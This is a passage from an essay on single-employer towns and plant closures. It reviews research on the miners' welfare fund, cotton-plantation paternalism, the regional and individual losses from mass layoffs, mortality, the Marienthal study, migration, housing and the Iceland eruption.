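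Gesell removed Boyle and Roche as trustees, ordered the fund to leave the union's bank, and limited damages to the last three years. A settlement in 1973 gave pensions to some miners whom the trustees had turned down, including certain disabled men who had failed the 20-in-30-years test. (Miners' pensions needed another rescue decades later, which took more than four years of lobbying according to the UMWA's *Pensions & Retiree Health Care*.)

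### Why cotton planters paid for loyalty

Southern cotton workers had a much less formal claim on their employers. Many were tenants or sharecroppers, who farmed part of a plantation and gave the owner rent or a share of the crop. Landowners supplied housing, credit and protection. Alston and Ferrie (1993), in *Paternalism in Agricultural Labor Contracts in the U.S. South*, treat this paternalism as an unwritten contract in which workers exchanged faithful service for things that money could not easily buy.

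The most important benefit patrons gave their workers was protection from physical violence, according to the summary of Alston and Ferrie's book (1999). Black workers had few civil rights, so they needed a powerful white person to stand up for them. A review for the Independent Institute adds that the patrons came from the same class that made and enforced the laws their workers needed protection from.

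Landowners benefited from helping families because cotton took a lot of hand labour, in fields too large for anyone to watch every worker. A family that left before the harvest might also be hard to replace. If helping one family cost a landowner $40 a year, but their loyalty saved $30 in supervision and $20 in finding new workers, the landowner would gain $10.

If the government offers the family the same help, they no longer need to be loyal to the landowner to get it. The landowner saves $40 but loses the $50 benefit of their loyalty, and so has a reason to oppose the programme. If a machine then picks the cotton, that benefit disappears, and the landowner would be happy for the government to take over the $40 expense.

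In an article about the 1930s, Alston and Ferrie attribute southern legislators' resistance to federal welfare to a desire to keep farm workers cheap and dependent on their landlords. In later work, they argue that after machines took over the cotton harvest in the 1950s and 1960s, landowners had little reason to keep helping their workers or to stop the federal government from doing so.

### Does the cotton argument hold up?

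Some tenants lost their place on the land before the mechanical cotton picker arrived. Heinicke and Grove, who studied the picker's spread, cite the economic historian Gavin Wright's view that federal farm programmes displaced tenants. From 1933 the government paid farmers to plant less cotton, so landowners needed fewer tenant families. This complicates an account that starts with the machine, but it fits the broader claim that landowners dropped people they no longer needed. Heinicke and Grove also conclude that southern social institutions did little to slow the picker's adoption. If landowners had felt a strong personal duty to their tenants, more of them might have put off buying a picker.

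Cause and effect may also have run the other way. Workers were leaving for cities, and landowners who could not find pickers had a good reason to buy machines, so the machines may have replaced some people who had already left.

The political half of the argument is less secure. Congress passed the Civil Rights Act in 1964 and the Voting Rights Act in 1965, while the harvest was still mechanising. Both laws made a landowner's protection less valuable, even on farms that still picked by hand, and weakened landowners' hold on southern politics. So landowners may have wanted to block federal welfare as much as before but lost the power to do it. Comparing the votes of politicians from places that mechanised early with those from places that mechanised late would be a better test than the national trend.

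Southern leaders may also have opposed federal programmes because they did not want Black people to receive the money. They did not object to public support in general, since Southern states had paid pensions to Confederate veterans, who were overwhelmingly white. If racial prejudice was the main motive, opposition should have continued even after mechanical pickers removed the need for cheap labour. Alston and Ferrie therefore have a better explanation of why landowners stopped helping workers than of why the federal welfare state grew.

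Plantations also differ from single-employer towns. A cotton county had many landowners, so workers could sometimes move to another farm, though the same racial laws applied there. Most Black workers could not vote and had no town council of their own, whereas Lexington's council could at least negotiate with Tyson. The landowners stayed in the county with their land and influence, and what they wanted from the government continued to affect the people they had stopped employing.

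### Can a share of output replace a job?

The coal royalty paid for pensions and medical care for years after most of the jobs had gone, far more than cotton workers got from their landlords' goodwill. But it helped miners displaced by machines much less than it helped pensioners and miners who still had work.

The royalty was too small to replace displaced miners' wages. If companies had paid 40 cents on every ton mined in 1960, and all of it had gone to the people who would have held the 246,000 lost jobs, each would have received about $675 a year. A miner on the basic wage of late 1952 ($18.25 a day) who worked the 1960 average of 191 days would have earned about $3,490. Replacing that in full would have taken a royalty of $2.07 a ton, or 44% of the value of the coal. Many displaced miners retired or found other work, so not all of them needed their full wages replaced, but companies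 that were losing customers to oil and gas could not have paid anything close to $2.07.

Displaced miners also had little control over who qualified. Gesell noted that courts would let the trustees' eligibility rules stand unless they were arbitrary or capricious, and his ruling did not list the one-year limit for unemployed miners among the breaches. A miner excluded by the rules had a much harder case than an eligible miner who sued the trustees for wasting his money.

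Most importantly, the claim on output still depended on working miners. Southern Exposure quotes Lewis as saying that the mine owners could end the fund by refusing to renew it when a contract ran out. The union could threaten a strike in response, but only working miners could strike, and they had their own wages to think about. The union won wage increases in 1955, 1956 and 1958, but the royalty did not rise.

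The last of these deals added $2 to the daily wage in two steps during 1959. At the 1960 output of 12.83 tons per worker per day, that was about 16 cents a ton. If the union had taken the money as a royalty instead, the rate would have been about 56 cents a ton, and the fund could have collected up to $65 million more in the year its trustees cut off the unemployed.

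## How long do the losses of work, income and health last?

Workers displaced by a closure can recover elsewhere while their town keeps shrinking. The town can also recover even if they never do. For example, suppose 1,000 adults live in a town after its plant closes. The 700 with jobs earn $40,000 a year each, and the other 300 each receive $10,000 a year in benefits. The employment rate is 70% and the average income is $31,000. Then 200 of the jobless adults move to a city, where they stay jobless and receive the same benefits. The town's employment rate rises to 87.5% and its average income to $36,250, although nobody has found a job or had an increase in income.

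A region can also lose more employment than its workers do. Gathmann, Helm and Schönberg (2020), in *Spillover Effects of Mass Layoffs*, followed regions and workers in Germany. The regions lost many more jobs than the original layoffs had cut, but the people who worked there at the time lost far less. Workers under 50 lost no employment, because they moved to jobs elsewhere.

### Do the jobs come back?

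After a mass layoff at an Italian factory, local employment in its industry usually stays lower. Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini (2023), in *The long-term effects of mass layoffs*, found that such a layoff cut this employment by 22%, and that the loss persisted nine years later.

Italy has 610 local labour markets, which are areas where most people both live and work. In a 2022 working paper, Celli, Cerqua and Pellegrini studied 24 where a manufacturing plant suddenly cut at least 100 jobs between 2008 and 2011. They compared each one with a group drawn from the five most similar areas in the same part of Italy, judged by employment, income, population and other measures over the previous four years. The gap in employment in the affected industry grew over time, and by the fifth year after the layoff it was almost 30% lower than in the comparison areas.

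The rest of the local economy barely changed. Other factories did not shrink measurably, but they did not hire the laid-off workers either. The estimated job multiplier is therefore close to 1, although 24 cases are too few to rule out a modest loss in a large sector like services. Celli and colleagues also excluded layoffs where the area had recovered the lost jobs within a year, so the average Italian layoff probably did less lasting damage than they estimate.

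A fall in an industry's employment is also different from a rise in joblessness. A machine operator who becomes a lorry driver counts as a loss to manufacturing but still has a job. Average income per person hardly changed in the affected areas, which suggests that many people found another source of income or left.

Recovery was harder in poorer parts of the country. In a follow-up in Italian, *Valutazione dell’impatto di licenziamenti di massa sul mercato del lavoro*, Celli and colleagues found that nine years after the mass layoffs, the affected industry in central and southern Italy had lost 32% of its jobs. The estimated loss in the north was 17%, but too imprecise to distinguish from zero.

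Regions in Canada seem to have lost many more jobs outside the mines than in them after mines closed. In *Studies on the Effects of Mine Closures in Canada*, Dallaire-Fortier (2025) built a database of 947 mines from old government maps and other records, then tracked regional employment for ten years after closures. For each mining job lost, the region lost on average four jobs in related industries, such as construction and transport, and six in businesses that depend on local spending, such as food and hospitality. Counting the mining job itself, that is a job multiplier of 11, compared with 1.2 and 2.18 in the forecasts for Lexington.

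It's hard to take a multiplier of 11 literally. Suppose a mine with 200 workers closes in a region with 20,000 jobs in construction and transport. If those industries shrink by 4%, they lose 800 jobs, or four for each miner. But a fall in metal prices might have both closed the mine and directly eliminated 1% of the construction and transport jobs, so the closure would not have caused 200 of the 800 job losses. Because these industries employ far more people than the mine, a small error in estimating how much the closure shrank them becomes a large error in the number of jobs lost per miner.

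Employment in related industries did not begin to fall until about five years after a mine closed, when it dropped by 2 to 5%. Dallaire-Fortier suggests that these industries lost business from the mine and that former miners with similar skills had saturated the local market. If Lexington follows this pattern, some of its losses will come long after the first emergency help has ended.

Town budgets also changed slowly. Dallaire-Fortier and Giacomo Rella compared Northern Ontario towns that lost a mine with towns in the region that did not, and interviewed 15 local officials and others who knew the towns. Over seven years, revenue fell while total spending stayed fairly stable. The towns protected transport and environmental services but cut recreation, and they relied more on fees from residents and less on government grants. They also put off large repairs, some of which the mining companies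 used to pay for.

### Why coal regions recovered and their men did not

Nine or ten years may be too short to see a full recovery. Fritzsche (2024), in *De-Industrialization, Local Joblessness and The Male-Female Employment Gap*, followed mining regions in Belgium, France, West Germany, and England and Wales from 1960 to 2010. Because some of these regions might have declined even with their mines open, Fritzsche estimated the loss of mining jobs from how much coal-bearing rock lay beneath them and how quickly imported oil and coal replaced domestic coal, neither of which the regions could control. In the 1950s, the regions that later lost the most had been growing at about the same rate as the others.

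Within 30 years, the share of working-age people with jobs in the affected regions had recovered relative to other regions, but the affected regions were smaller than they would have been. A region with one standard deviation more exposure to the shock had about 10% lower employment growth and 11% lower population growth by 2010. For example, if a region that would otherwise have had 60,000 workers among 100,000 working-age people had 10% fewer workers and 11% fewer people, it would have 54,000 workers among 89,000 people. Its employment rate would be 60.7% instead of 60%.

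The recovery was also entirely among women. Between 1960 and 2010, men's employment rate fell 4% more in the average coal region than elsewhere, while women's rose 18% more. Only about 35% of women in coal regions had jobs in 1960, so their extra gain amounted to about six percentage points, compared with an extra loss of three or four points for men.

Households may still have been worse off. If a miner lost his job and his wife took a part-time one, the employment rate would stay the same, but the couple would probably earn less. Fritzsche had no data on households or working hours, so we don't know how often this happened. Unemployment also stayed higher in the coal regions, and an earlier study by Fritzsche and a co-author found that output per person grew more slowly there.

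British women did not gain in every industry. In *Mining closure, gender and employment reallocations*, Aragón, Rud and Toews (2015) mapped the 211 underground coal mines open in England and Wales in 1981 and used four censuses to compare districts close to them with districts farther away. The industry employed almost 240,000 people in 1981, around 60,000 in 1991 and 6,000 in 2011.

After the closures, local factories employed more men and fewer women. Aragón and colleagues argue that factories could hire former miners for lower wages than before because the men had lost their well-paid alternative. In the average mining district, women's share of manufacturing jobs fell by three percentage points. The same shift happened in services but was much smaller.

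This is compatible with Fritzsche's results, because women's losses and gains came at different times and in different industries. In the 1960s, women in the coal regions also had a harder time finding work, even though the mines had employed hardly any of them. Women's employment caught up over the following decades as more women joined the labour force. In the British mining districts, most of the additional jobs for women were in services.

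Population and labour force participation fell persistently near the British mines. Earlier research that Aragón and colleagues summarise found that unemployment in the coalfields did not change much, because many men retired early or officials classed them as permanently sick. Mark, Rafaty and Schwarz (2022), in *Spatial-temporal dynamics of employment shocks in declining coal mining regions*, found that one mine closure raised a US county's unemployment rate by 0.056 percentage points, and that the effect faded within two or three years. The US effect may look mild for a similar reason, since many of the people who were no longer counted as unemployed could still have been without work.

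### What happens to displaced workers' pay?

Studies that track individual workers are not skewed by changes in who lives in the town. *Earnings Losses of Displaced Workers* (Jacobson, LaLonde and Sullivan, 1993) used administrative records from Pennsylvania to follow people who had spent at least six years with one firm. It compared those who left during mass layoffs with similar workers who stayed. The displaced workers' earnings began to slip about three years before they left and dropped sharply when they lost the job. Five years later, they were still earning about 25% less than they otherwise would have.

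Pay might not recover for several reasons. Some workers had skills that were worth more to their old employer than to anyone else. Others had earned more than the going rate for their work and could only find new jobs at that rate. Still others had accepted low pay early in their careers in return for higher pay later, and lost their jobs before they received it. Jacobson and colleagues found larger losses among workers from very large firms and in regions with weak job growth, both of which are common in single-employer towns.

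Their estimate may exaggerate the loss because they compared displaced workers with people who kept their jobs throughout the study. Most of the displaced workers could not have expected to keep their jobs for a decade even without the layoff, since ordinary workers sometimes lose jobs too. Firms may also lay off their least productive workers first. Kodrzycki (2007) avoided some of these problems by comparing permanently displaced workers with similar workers whose employers had laid them off and then unexpectedly called them back. A decade later, the permanently displaced workers were earning 11 to 17% less, according to Celli and colleagues.

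The losses can last for most of a career. Von Wachter and co-authors (2009) studied Americans who lost their jobs in the early 1980s. These workers initially earned about 30% less than they would have otherwise, and 15 to 20 years later they still earned about 20% less.

Car manufacturing in Australia ended more recently. Ford, General Motors and Toyota announced in 2013 and 2014 that they would stop making cars there, and the last plants closed in 2017. About 14,000 people lost their jobs, including workers at suppliers. In *Worker Impacts from the Shutdown of a National Manufacturing Industry*, Abayasekara, de New and Johnston (2025) used tax records to compare 4,115 blue-collar car workers with the same number of workers in other manufacturing or construction. They matched workers by detailed occupation, for example forklift drivers from car plants with forklift drivers from drinks factories.

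| Car workers compared with matched workers | Employment, 2018/19 | Employment, 2021/22 | Pay, 2017/18 | Pay, 2021/22 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All lower-skilled | −7.4 points | −2.6 points | −36% | −20% |
| Older lower-skilled | −11.5 points | −4.6 points | −44% | nearly −30% |
| All higher-skilled | −4.6 points | −1.2 points | −16% | −9% |
| Younger higher-skilled | little change | little change | −7% | recovered |

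Most of these workers found jobs again, but many of the jobs paid much less. By 2021/22, the share of lower-skilled car workers who had moved to a different kind of occupation was 19 percentage points higher than in the comparison group. Unlike a skilled electrician, who could do the same work for another firm, someone who had spent decades assembling cars often had to start in a new occupation.

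The pay figures include only people who earned a salary that year. If the lowest-paid workers stopped working, the average pay of the rest would have risen, just as the average income rose in the imaginary town. So some of the apparent recovery between 2017 and 2022 may not be real. The estimated losses may also be too small at every date. Abayasekara and colleagues identified car workers by their industry and home area in 2011, and a few of them may never have lost their jobs.

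British miners did much worse. *Job Displacement Costs of Phasing Out Coal* (Rud, Simmons, Toews and Aragón, 2024) found that displaced miners' hourly wages fell by about 40% and their earnings by 80 to 90% in the year after they lost their jobs. Earnings presumably fell further because many of the miners had little or no work that year. Wages and earnings were both still well below their expected level 15 years later. Part of the difference is probably that the Australian car workers lived in urban and suburban areas with other employers and had at least two years' warning.

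### Do closures shorten lives?

*Job Displacement and Mortality* (Sullivan and von Wachter, 2009) linked the earnings records of long-serving male workers in Pennsylvania to death records. Men who lost their jobs in mass layoffs in the 1970s and 1980s were 50 to 100% more likely to die in the following year than otherwise expected. If 4 in every 1,000 such men would normally die in a year, that means 2 to 4 extra deaths per 1,000 displaced men.

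The men's risk of death was still 10 to 15% higher 20 years later. If it stayed that much higher for the rest of their lives, a man who lost his job at 40 would live 1 to 1.5 years less on average. Men who lost more of their earnings tended to have larger increases in mortality. This suggests that lost income was part of the cause, though poor health can also reduce earnings.

Closures may also harm people who never worked at the plant. In *Association Between Automotive Assembly Plant Closures and Opioid Overdose Mortality in the United States*, Venkataramani and colleagues (2020) studied 112 counties in areas that relied heavily on car manufacturing. Between 1999 and 2016, 29 of them were near an assembly plant that closed. Five years after a closure, 8.6 more adults per 100,000 died of opioid overdoses each year than expected from the other counties, an increase of 85%. In a county with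 50,000 working-age adults, that is about four extra deaths a year.

The rise was largest among white men aged 18 to 34. Many of them were probably too young to have built a career at the plant, so they may have lost the prospect of a good job more than an actual one. The study measured deaths by county, so it doesn't show how many of the dead were displaced workers or their relatives. The supply of opioids was also changing quickly in these years. If more dangerous drugs happened to reach counties with closures before other counties, the estimated effect of the closures would include some deaths they did not cause.

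Abayasekara and colleagues found no similar harm among Australia's car workers. The workers did not use psychological therapy more often after the closures, and lower-skilled workers became slightly less likely to take medication for anxiety, depression or sleep problems. By 2021/22 their use was 3.8 percentage points lower than the comparison group's.

The car workers had counselling at work, large redundancy payments and support centres that stayed open for up to 26 months after the closures. They also knew that the whole industry was ending, so they may have blamed themselves less than workers who lose their jobs individually. But treatment is an imperfect measure of health, because the public records omit workers who saw an employer's counsellor and those who were miserable but never asked for help. Abayasekara and colleagues did not study deaths, so their results do not contradict the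 evidence from Pennsylvania.

### What did people in Marienthal do with their time?

Earnings and death records say little about how people live after the work has gone. The classic study of that is from Marienthal, an Austrian village of almost 1,500 people near Vienna whose textile mill closed in 1929 and 1930. The social scientists Marie Jahoda, Paul Lazarsfeld and Hans Zeisel published it in 1933 as *Die Arbeitslosen von Marienthal* ("The Unemployed of Marienthal"). When their team arrived in late 1931, about three-quarters of the village's 478 families were living on unemployment payments. (The village much later became the site of an Austrian job guarantee.)

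The team combined statistics with close observation. They opened a file on every family, collected life stories, and asked people to fill in a timetable of their day. They also recorded what families ate, read schoolchildren's essays, and counted how often people stopped as they walked along the main street. To win the villagers' trust, the researchers handed out clothes and arranged free medical consultations.

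The villagers read less and were less active in politics than before, although they had far more free time and the team had expected them to use some of it for both. Loans from the workers' library fell by about half between 1929 and 1931, even though the library had stopped charging for them. Subscriptions to the main Social Democratic newspaper fell by 60% between 1927 and 1930, although the unemployed could get it at a reduced price. Clubs and political parties also lost members.

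Men found it hard to say what they had done all day. Their timetables often listed little besides getting up, eating lunch and going to bed. Most of the men the researchers watched walking down the main street stopped at least twice. Women were busier because they still had to cook, clean and look after children, with less money. Even so, many said they would rather be back in the mill, and not only for the wages.

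The researchers looked more closely at 100 families and judged that 16 were unbroken, meaning they still made plans and looked for work. Another 48 were resigned. They kept the household in order but expected little from the future. The other 36 were in despair or apathetic. The groups that coped worse had lower incomes, from 34 schillings a month per adult in the unbroken families down to 19 in the apathetic ones (counting each child as a fraction of an adult). Money seems to have made a large difference to how families coped, though those who coped better may also have been better at finding money.

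The study is limited in important ways because it covers one village for a few months and has no comparison group. The Depression was affecting all of Austria, so people in places with working mills may also have been giving up newspapers and clubs. The team had no measurements from before the closure for most of what it observed, including how men spent their days. Unemployment payments were also low and could run out, and there were few jobs anywhere in the country. The findings are strong evidence that free time is not enough to keep people active, but they can't separate the effect of losing work from the effect of being poor.

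Later evidence also suggests that job loss can draw some people into public life. *Economic Shocks, Opportunity Costs, and the Supply of Politicians* (2024) reports that people who lost their jobs in mass layoffs became more likely to join a political party and to run for their local council, and that the increase in candidacies lasted 12 years. One likely reason is that a council seat becomes more attractive when private employers have less to offer. Only a few people in any town can win a seat, so this could happen even where most of the unemployed were withdrawing from politics.

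### Why do the estimates differ so much?

The state of the wider economy explains some of the variation. When large Spanish factories moved abroad before the 2008 financial crisis, the local industry lost only 0.6 to 0.7 jobs for each job at the closed plant, according to a 2018 study that Celli and colleagues cite, apparently because other local firms in the industry hired some of the workers. The Italian layoffs happened during and just after the crisis, when local firms had much less reason to hire.

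The size of the layoff relative to the local workforce matters too. Cutting 100 jobs is a small shock to an area with 50,000 workers, whereas Tyson's layoffs were a huge one for Dawson County. *How do mass lay-offs affect regional economies?*, a study of European regions between 2008 and 2018, found persistent job losses that were worse on average in rural regions. Most studies of places cover areas much larger than a single town, so their averages probably understate the losses in towns where one plant provided most of the work.

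Results also depend on how large an area researchers study. Suppose a plant closes in a small town and half of its workers move to a city 30 miles away for new jobs. A study of the town will count them as lost residents, while a study of the whole region will count them as employed. The regional study will also include city suppliers that lost business, but it may miss the town's empty shops because the city has so many more shops.

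Finally, whether a worker appears to have recovered depends on what researchers measure. If a former Tyson worker moves from Lexington to a lower-paid job in Garden City within a few months, a study of employment would count the worker as fully recovered by then, but a study of earnings might still find a loss 20 years later.

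## Who leaves, who stays, and does moving help?

The standard prediction in economics is that workers will leave a town that loses its main employer until living there is no worse than living elsewhere. Suppose wages are $20 an hour in two similar towns, and then a closure pushes them down to $15 in one. Some of its workers move to the other town. Wages start to rise in the town they left because fewer people compete for the remaining jobs, while the newcomers hold wages down in the other. People stop moving when nobody can gain from it.

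Pay may still differ at that point, because cheap housing can make up for low wages. Glaeser and Gyourko (2005), in *Urban Decline and Durable Housing*, give the condition roughly as follows:

wages + amenities − housing costs = what similar people could get elsewhere

Amenities are the things that make a place pleasant to live in, such as warm winters. If people moved fast enough to keep this equation true, a closure would do little lasting harm to workers, and most of the loss would fall on owners of local property.

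### How many people move?

Foote, Grosz and Stevens (2019), in *Locate Your Nearest Exit*, examined four ways a local labour force can shrink after a mass layoff: people move out, fewer people move in, workers retire, or they go onto disability insurance. Over about two decades, these accounted for more than half of the decline in the labour force, and people moving out accounted for the largest share. Most of the rest were presumably people who stayed but stopped looking for work, a group that became more important during and after the recession of 2007 to 2009.

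Migration therefore explains much of the fall in the labour force, but the fall is small. For Lexington, McCoy took from this research an average fall of 0.19 people per layoff, or 190 people after 1,000 layoffs. If the four channels accounted for 60% of that fall, only 114 people would have moved, retired or gone onto disability insurance because of the layoffs.

Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2025) found in *Places versus people* that Chinese import competition made American workers less likely to move away. They followed workers from 2000 to 2019 in commuting zones, groups of counties that form one local labour market. Some zones specialised in goods that China began exporting in large amounts, such as furniture and textiles. To separate the effect of Chinese competition from changes in American demand, they measured how fast China's exports of the same goods to eight other rich countries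 grew.

Migration reduced employment in the exposed areas, but only because fewer workers arrived. Compared with an average area of the same size, an area with 100,000 working-age adults and exposure one standard deviation above average had about 290 fewer workers leave for jobs elsewhere by 2019 and 580 fewer arrive, a net loss of 290.

Studies may disagree about departures partly because they use areas of different sizes, since a short move can cross a county line but stay within a commuting zone. A mass layoff may also hit one county while its neighbours are hiring, whereas Chinese imports hurt many factory towns at once. Autor and colleagues could locate people only if they had jobs, so they may have missed some departures by counting workers who moved away and found no job as jobless rather than as migrants.

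### The jobs came back for other people

By 2019 the exposed areas had gained more jobs than they had lost, but a smaller share of their residents were working. Suppose 70,000 of the 100,000 adults in the example had jobs in 2000, and nothing would have changed without the extra Chinese competition. By Autor and colleagues' estimates, the area loses 1,400 factory jobs and gains 3,500 others, so 72,100 people have jobs. The employment rate falls by about one percentage point, to 69%. That implies a working-age population of about 104,500, so the area has about 2,400 more people without work as well as 2,100 more workers.

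All of the net job growth came after 2010. Most of it went to immigrants in their first American jobs and to young people who were children in 2000. More than half of the new jobs were in health and education, and many of the others were in shops and restaurants. Factory workers who changed sector accounted for only about 6% of the growth outside manufacturing.

The people who had worked in the exposed factories in 2000 did less well. In 2010 their employment rate was about one percentage point lower than that of factory workers in less exposed areas. Most of that gap had closed by 2019, but those who started in the lowest-paid third of earners were still less likely to reach the top third. They mostly adapted without moving. Exposed factory workers were 2.5 points more likely to have a job outside manufacturing in the same area, and 1.6 points less likely to have a job in another area.

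A commuting zone usually has many employers, so a town with one plant probably has a worse chance of regaining its jobs.

### Staying put in New England's mill towns

Unemployment insurance and other benefits may not fully explain why modern workers stay. New Englanders also stayed when their textile industry began to collapse in the 1920s, and the region had no unemployment insurance until 1935. By that year, all the mills had closed in Manchester, New Hampshire, a town the Amoskeag Manufacturing Company had designed. The mills had once employed more than 15,000 people.

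*The Effect of Deindustrialization on Local Economies* (Choi 2023) compares New England towns by the share of their workers in textiles in 1900 and follows men from one census to the next. For each additional 10 percentage points of workers in textiles, men became 1.5 points less likely to leave during the 1920s and 2.2 points less likely during the 1930s. The working-age populations of textile towns did not measurably fall relative to those of other towns. This result depends on an adjustment for immigration, because textile towns had many foreign-born residents and new quotas cut arrivals in the 1920s.

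Departures had already fallen by the 1930 census, when the Depression had only just begun, so a lack of jobs elsewhere in the 1930s probably doesn't fully explain why fewer people left. Most adult men stayed in the labour force, and more of them took up farming, which paid less.

Choi also used trade directories to identify 84 closures of large mills between 1920 and 1930. Choi compared children who were 11 to 14 when a mill closed with people from the same town who were 20 to 23, then compared that difference with the difference between the same age groups in similar towns where no large mill had closed. The children in the closure towns were three percentage points more likely to finish eighth grade. Many young people in the region left school for work at around 14, so with fewer jobs available, families gave up less income by keeping them in school.

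The extra schooling did not help them much. By 1940 they were no more likely to have moved away, and those who worked for wages earned about 5% less than expected. An additional year of school raised earnings by only about 4% at the time, and it meant one less year of work experience. Most of these young people were still looking for work in a region that had lost its main industry.

### Why do people stay?

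People have to pay for a move before they earn anything from it, and New England's poorer residents were the least likely to leave. For each additional 10 percentage points of a town's labour force that worked in textiles, men who did not own a home became 1.2 percentage points less likely to leave relative to men who did. Owners without a mortgage were more likely to leave than owners with one. Choi treats this as suggestive evidence, since wealthier people differ in other ways.

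Relatives also helped people get through bad times. Young workers in textile towns became more likely to live with extended family, which saves rent but usually means staying nearby. Moving can also hurt a partner's career. *Household location choices* (Feuillade, 2023) found that when couples move, their total income typically falls, and that moves favour the man's career even if the woman earned more. The study covers couples in general, but a displaced worker in a closure town whose partner still has a job at the school faces a similar problem, because moving might mean giving up the household's only remaining wage.

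People may also not know what they could earn elsewhere, or may not be able to risk finding out. *The Gift of Moving* (Nakamura, Sigurdsson and Steinsson, 2016) cites an experiment in which an $8.50 incentive, the price of a bus ticket, got some workers to move and had large effects on their later economic outcomes. A gain that large would justify the fare, but some of the workers probably feared spending scarce money on a trip and coming back with nothing.

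Some workers have nowhere better to go. A Lexington meatpacker can look for similar work in another packing town, but a furniture worker whose factory closed because of Chinese imports would have found other furniture towns cutting jobs too. Autor and colleagues list this as one possible reason fewer people left. They also suggest that benefits go further where living costs have fallen, but their data cannot show how much each reason matters.

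### When the mortgage is larger than the house's value

Falling house prices make staying cheaper for tenants, but they can make leaving expensive for owners. Suppose a couple bought a house for $120,000 and still owe $100,000 when the plant closes. The house is now worth $70,000. If they sell and pay 6% in selling costs, they receive $65,800 and need another $34,200 to pay off the lender. A deposit on a flat and a removal van bring the cost of leaving to about $39,000.

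A job in a city 200 miles away would leave them $5,000 a year better off after tax and higher rent, so they would need almost eight years to recover the $39,000. If they had owned the house outright, they would have left town with about $61,000 in cash after paying for the move.

The couple lost $50,000 when the price of their house fell, whether or not they move. But if they stay, they can keep making monthly payments, while to sell, they would need $34,200 at once, just after one of them has lost a job. They could rent out the house instead, but tenants are scarce in a town that is losing jobs. They could also stop paying and let the lender take the house, which would damage their credit and, in some places, leave them owing the difference.

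But mortgages can't be the main reason people stay, because tenants in New England, who had no house to sell, were even less likely to leave than owners. A shortage of cash explains both patterns better, because owners without a mortgage could sell their house to pay for the move, while tenants and heavily indebted owners could not.

### Why house prices fall before the population does

House prices fall so far because houses last for decades after the jobs that justified building them have gone. Builders put up homes only where they can sell them for at least what they cost to build. In a growing city, they can meet most of the extra demand with new houses, so prices rise only a little. When demand falls, the existing houses remain, so their prices drop until someone is willing to live in them. The population then shrinks slowly as houses decay and owners don't replace them.

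Glaeser and Gyourko tested this on 321 American cities that had at least 30,000 residents in 1970. Over a decade, each additional 1% of population that a shrinking city lost was associated with a further 1.8% fall in house prices. In growing cities, each additional 1% gained was associated with a rise of only 0.23%. These are correlations, but durable housing should produce this difference. Another sign is that many old industrial cities have houses worth less than they would cost to build. In 1990 that was true of almost 60% of owner-occupied single-unit homes in Midwestern central cities, according to a working-paper version of the study.

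This helps explain why a town can keep most of its people for years after losing its economic purpose. Low rents compensate tenants for low wages, so the equation at the start of this section can hold even though the town has stayed poor. But a tenant who chooses a low rent is much better off than an owner who has lost their savings. In the simple model, everyone rents, so it leaves out the problem of the couple with the mortgage.

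### Does moving make people better off?

People who move differ from people who stay, so comparing their later incomes does not isolate the effect of moving. The Icelandic study by Nakamura and colleagues avoids much of this problem because lava partly determined who moved.

On 23 January 1973, a volcano erupted at the edge of a fishing town of 5,200 people in the Westman Islands, off Iceland's southern coast. Everyone got out within hours, apart from one person who died. Over the next five months, lava and ash destroyed about 30% of the homes. A government fund paid the owners the replacement cost of their property, minus any mortgage. Most people eventually went back, but by the end of 1975, 42% of those who had lost their homes had not returned, compared with 27% of those whose homes survived. Before the eruption, the two groups were similar in age, family size and house value.

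Nakamura and colleagues then looked at tax records from 1981 to 2014. Among people who were under 25 at the time of the eruption, those who lost their homes earned about $3,040 a year more on average than those who didn't. They were also 11.4 percentage points more likely to have moved. If losing a home affected earnings only by making people move, the whole difference must come from the additional movers, who must have gained an average of about $26,600 a year ($3,040 ÷ 0.114).

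After adjusting for age, sex and other differences, the estimated earnings gain for young people who moved because of the lava is $27,500 a year, or 83% of the average earnings of those whose homes survived. They also got about 3.5 more years of schooling. A plain comparison of movers with stayers, however, shows the movers earning about $1,900 a year less.

The size of the gain is very uncertain, with a margin of error running from about $1,800 to $53,300 a year. Nakamura and colleagues emphasise this uncertainty in the version published in 2022. Losing a home may also have affected earnings in ways other than through moving. Nakamura and colleagues expect these effects to have been harmful, which would make the estimate too low. But the compensation gave families cash in place of a house, which might have helped some of them pay for education.

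People gained by leaving the town even though it was one of the richest in Iceland and most of them moved to places with lower average incomes. The likely reason is that fishing and fish processing provided about 70% of the town's income, compared with less than 15% nationally, so the town offered much more to someone suited to fishing than to a future lawyer or programmer. People who were well suited to the town tended to return even if they had lost their homes, so the estimated gain of $27,500 mostly describes people who were badly suited to it, not everyone who lived there.

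People over 25 did not gain measurably. They lost an estimated $3,900 or so a year, but the true change could easily be zero. They had already chosen careers, and a skilled fisherman in his forties could not easily become an engineer in Reykjavik. This may also help explain why families stay in declining towns. Parents usually decide whether to move, and they bear most of the cost, while their children get most of the benefit many years later.

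Single-employer towns also offer a narrow choice of careers, so the results for young people probably apply there fairly well. The results for older people are harder to apply, because the fishing industry recovered by 1974 and the islanders had jobs to go back to. A 50-year-old whose plant has closed has no such job, so moving could help that person more than it helped older Icelanders.

The eruption also shows how much people want to stay. Of those who lost their homes, 58% went back to the town, even though they had been compensated for their houses and so had no mortgage or unsold house to keep them there.

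### What happens to the people who remain?

Departures can help the people who stay by leaving fewer workers to compete for each job, but they also reduce the number of jobs, because the people who leave stop shopping and paying taxes in the town. The balance depends on who leaves. When a jobless tenant goes, the town loses a little spending and one competitor for work, whereas a dentist's departure may also eliminate the receptionist's job.

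The people who leave a declining town tend to be the ones it most needs. In the areas that faced Chinese competition, graduates became more likely to leave and people without degrees became less likely to. Glaeser and Gyourko argue that the most active workers leave declining cities and that people with weaker ties to work move into the cheap houses. They found that in the 1990s, American cities that grew less or shrank tended to have more poverty, but that this link disappeared once they accounted for the supply of cheap housing. So poverty may gather in declining cities partly because poor people can afford to live there.

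Newcomers are not always poor or out of work, though. Autor and colleagues found that more graduates also moved into the exposed areas, and that immigrants supplied much of the later job growth. A small town with one closed plant and no hospital or college probably has less to attract them.

Those who stay also split the cost of public services among fewer people. If a water system costs $2 million a year to run, a town of 10,000 pays $200 per person. If 2,000 people leave, the pipes still run down every street, so the cost rises to $250 per person. The town can charge more or let the system deteriorate, as the Northern Ontario mining towns did when they put off large repairs. Research that Autor and colleagues cite found that Chinese import competition reduced local tax revenue and public services in the United States, which may have made the affected places less attractive to new employers.

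## What does the departing employer owe?

The higher water bills and lost house values in a closure town do not appear in the employer's accounts. A departing employer has to pay only what a statute, a contract or a court requires. In the United States, courts have required very little beyond what statutes and contracts already do.

### Can a town sue to keep its mill?

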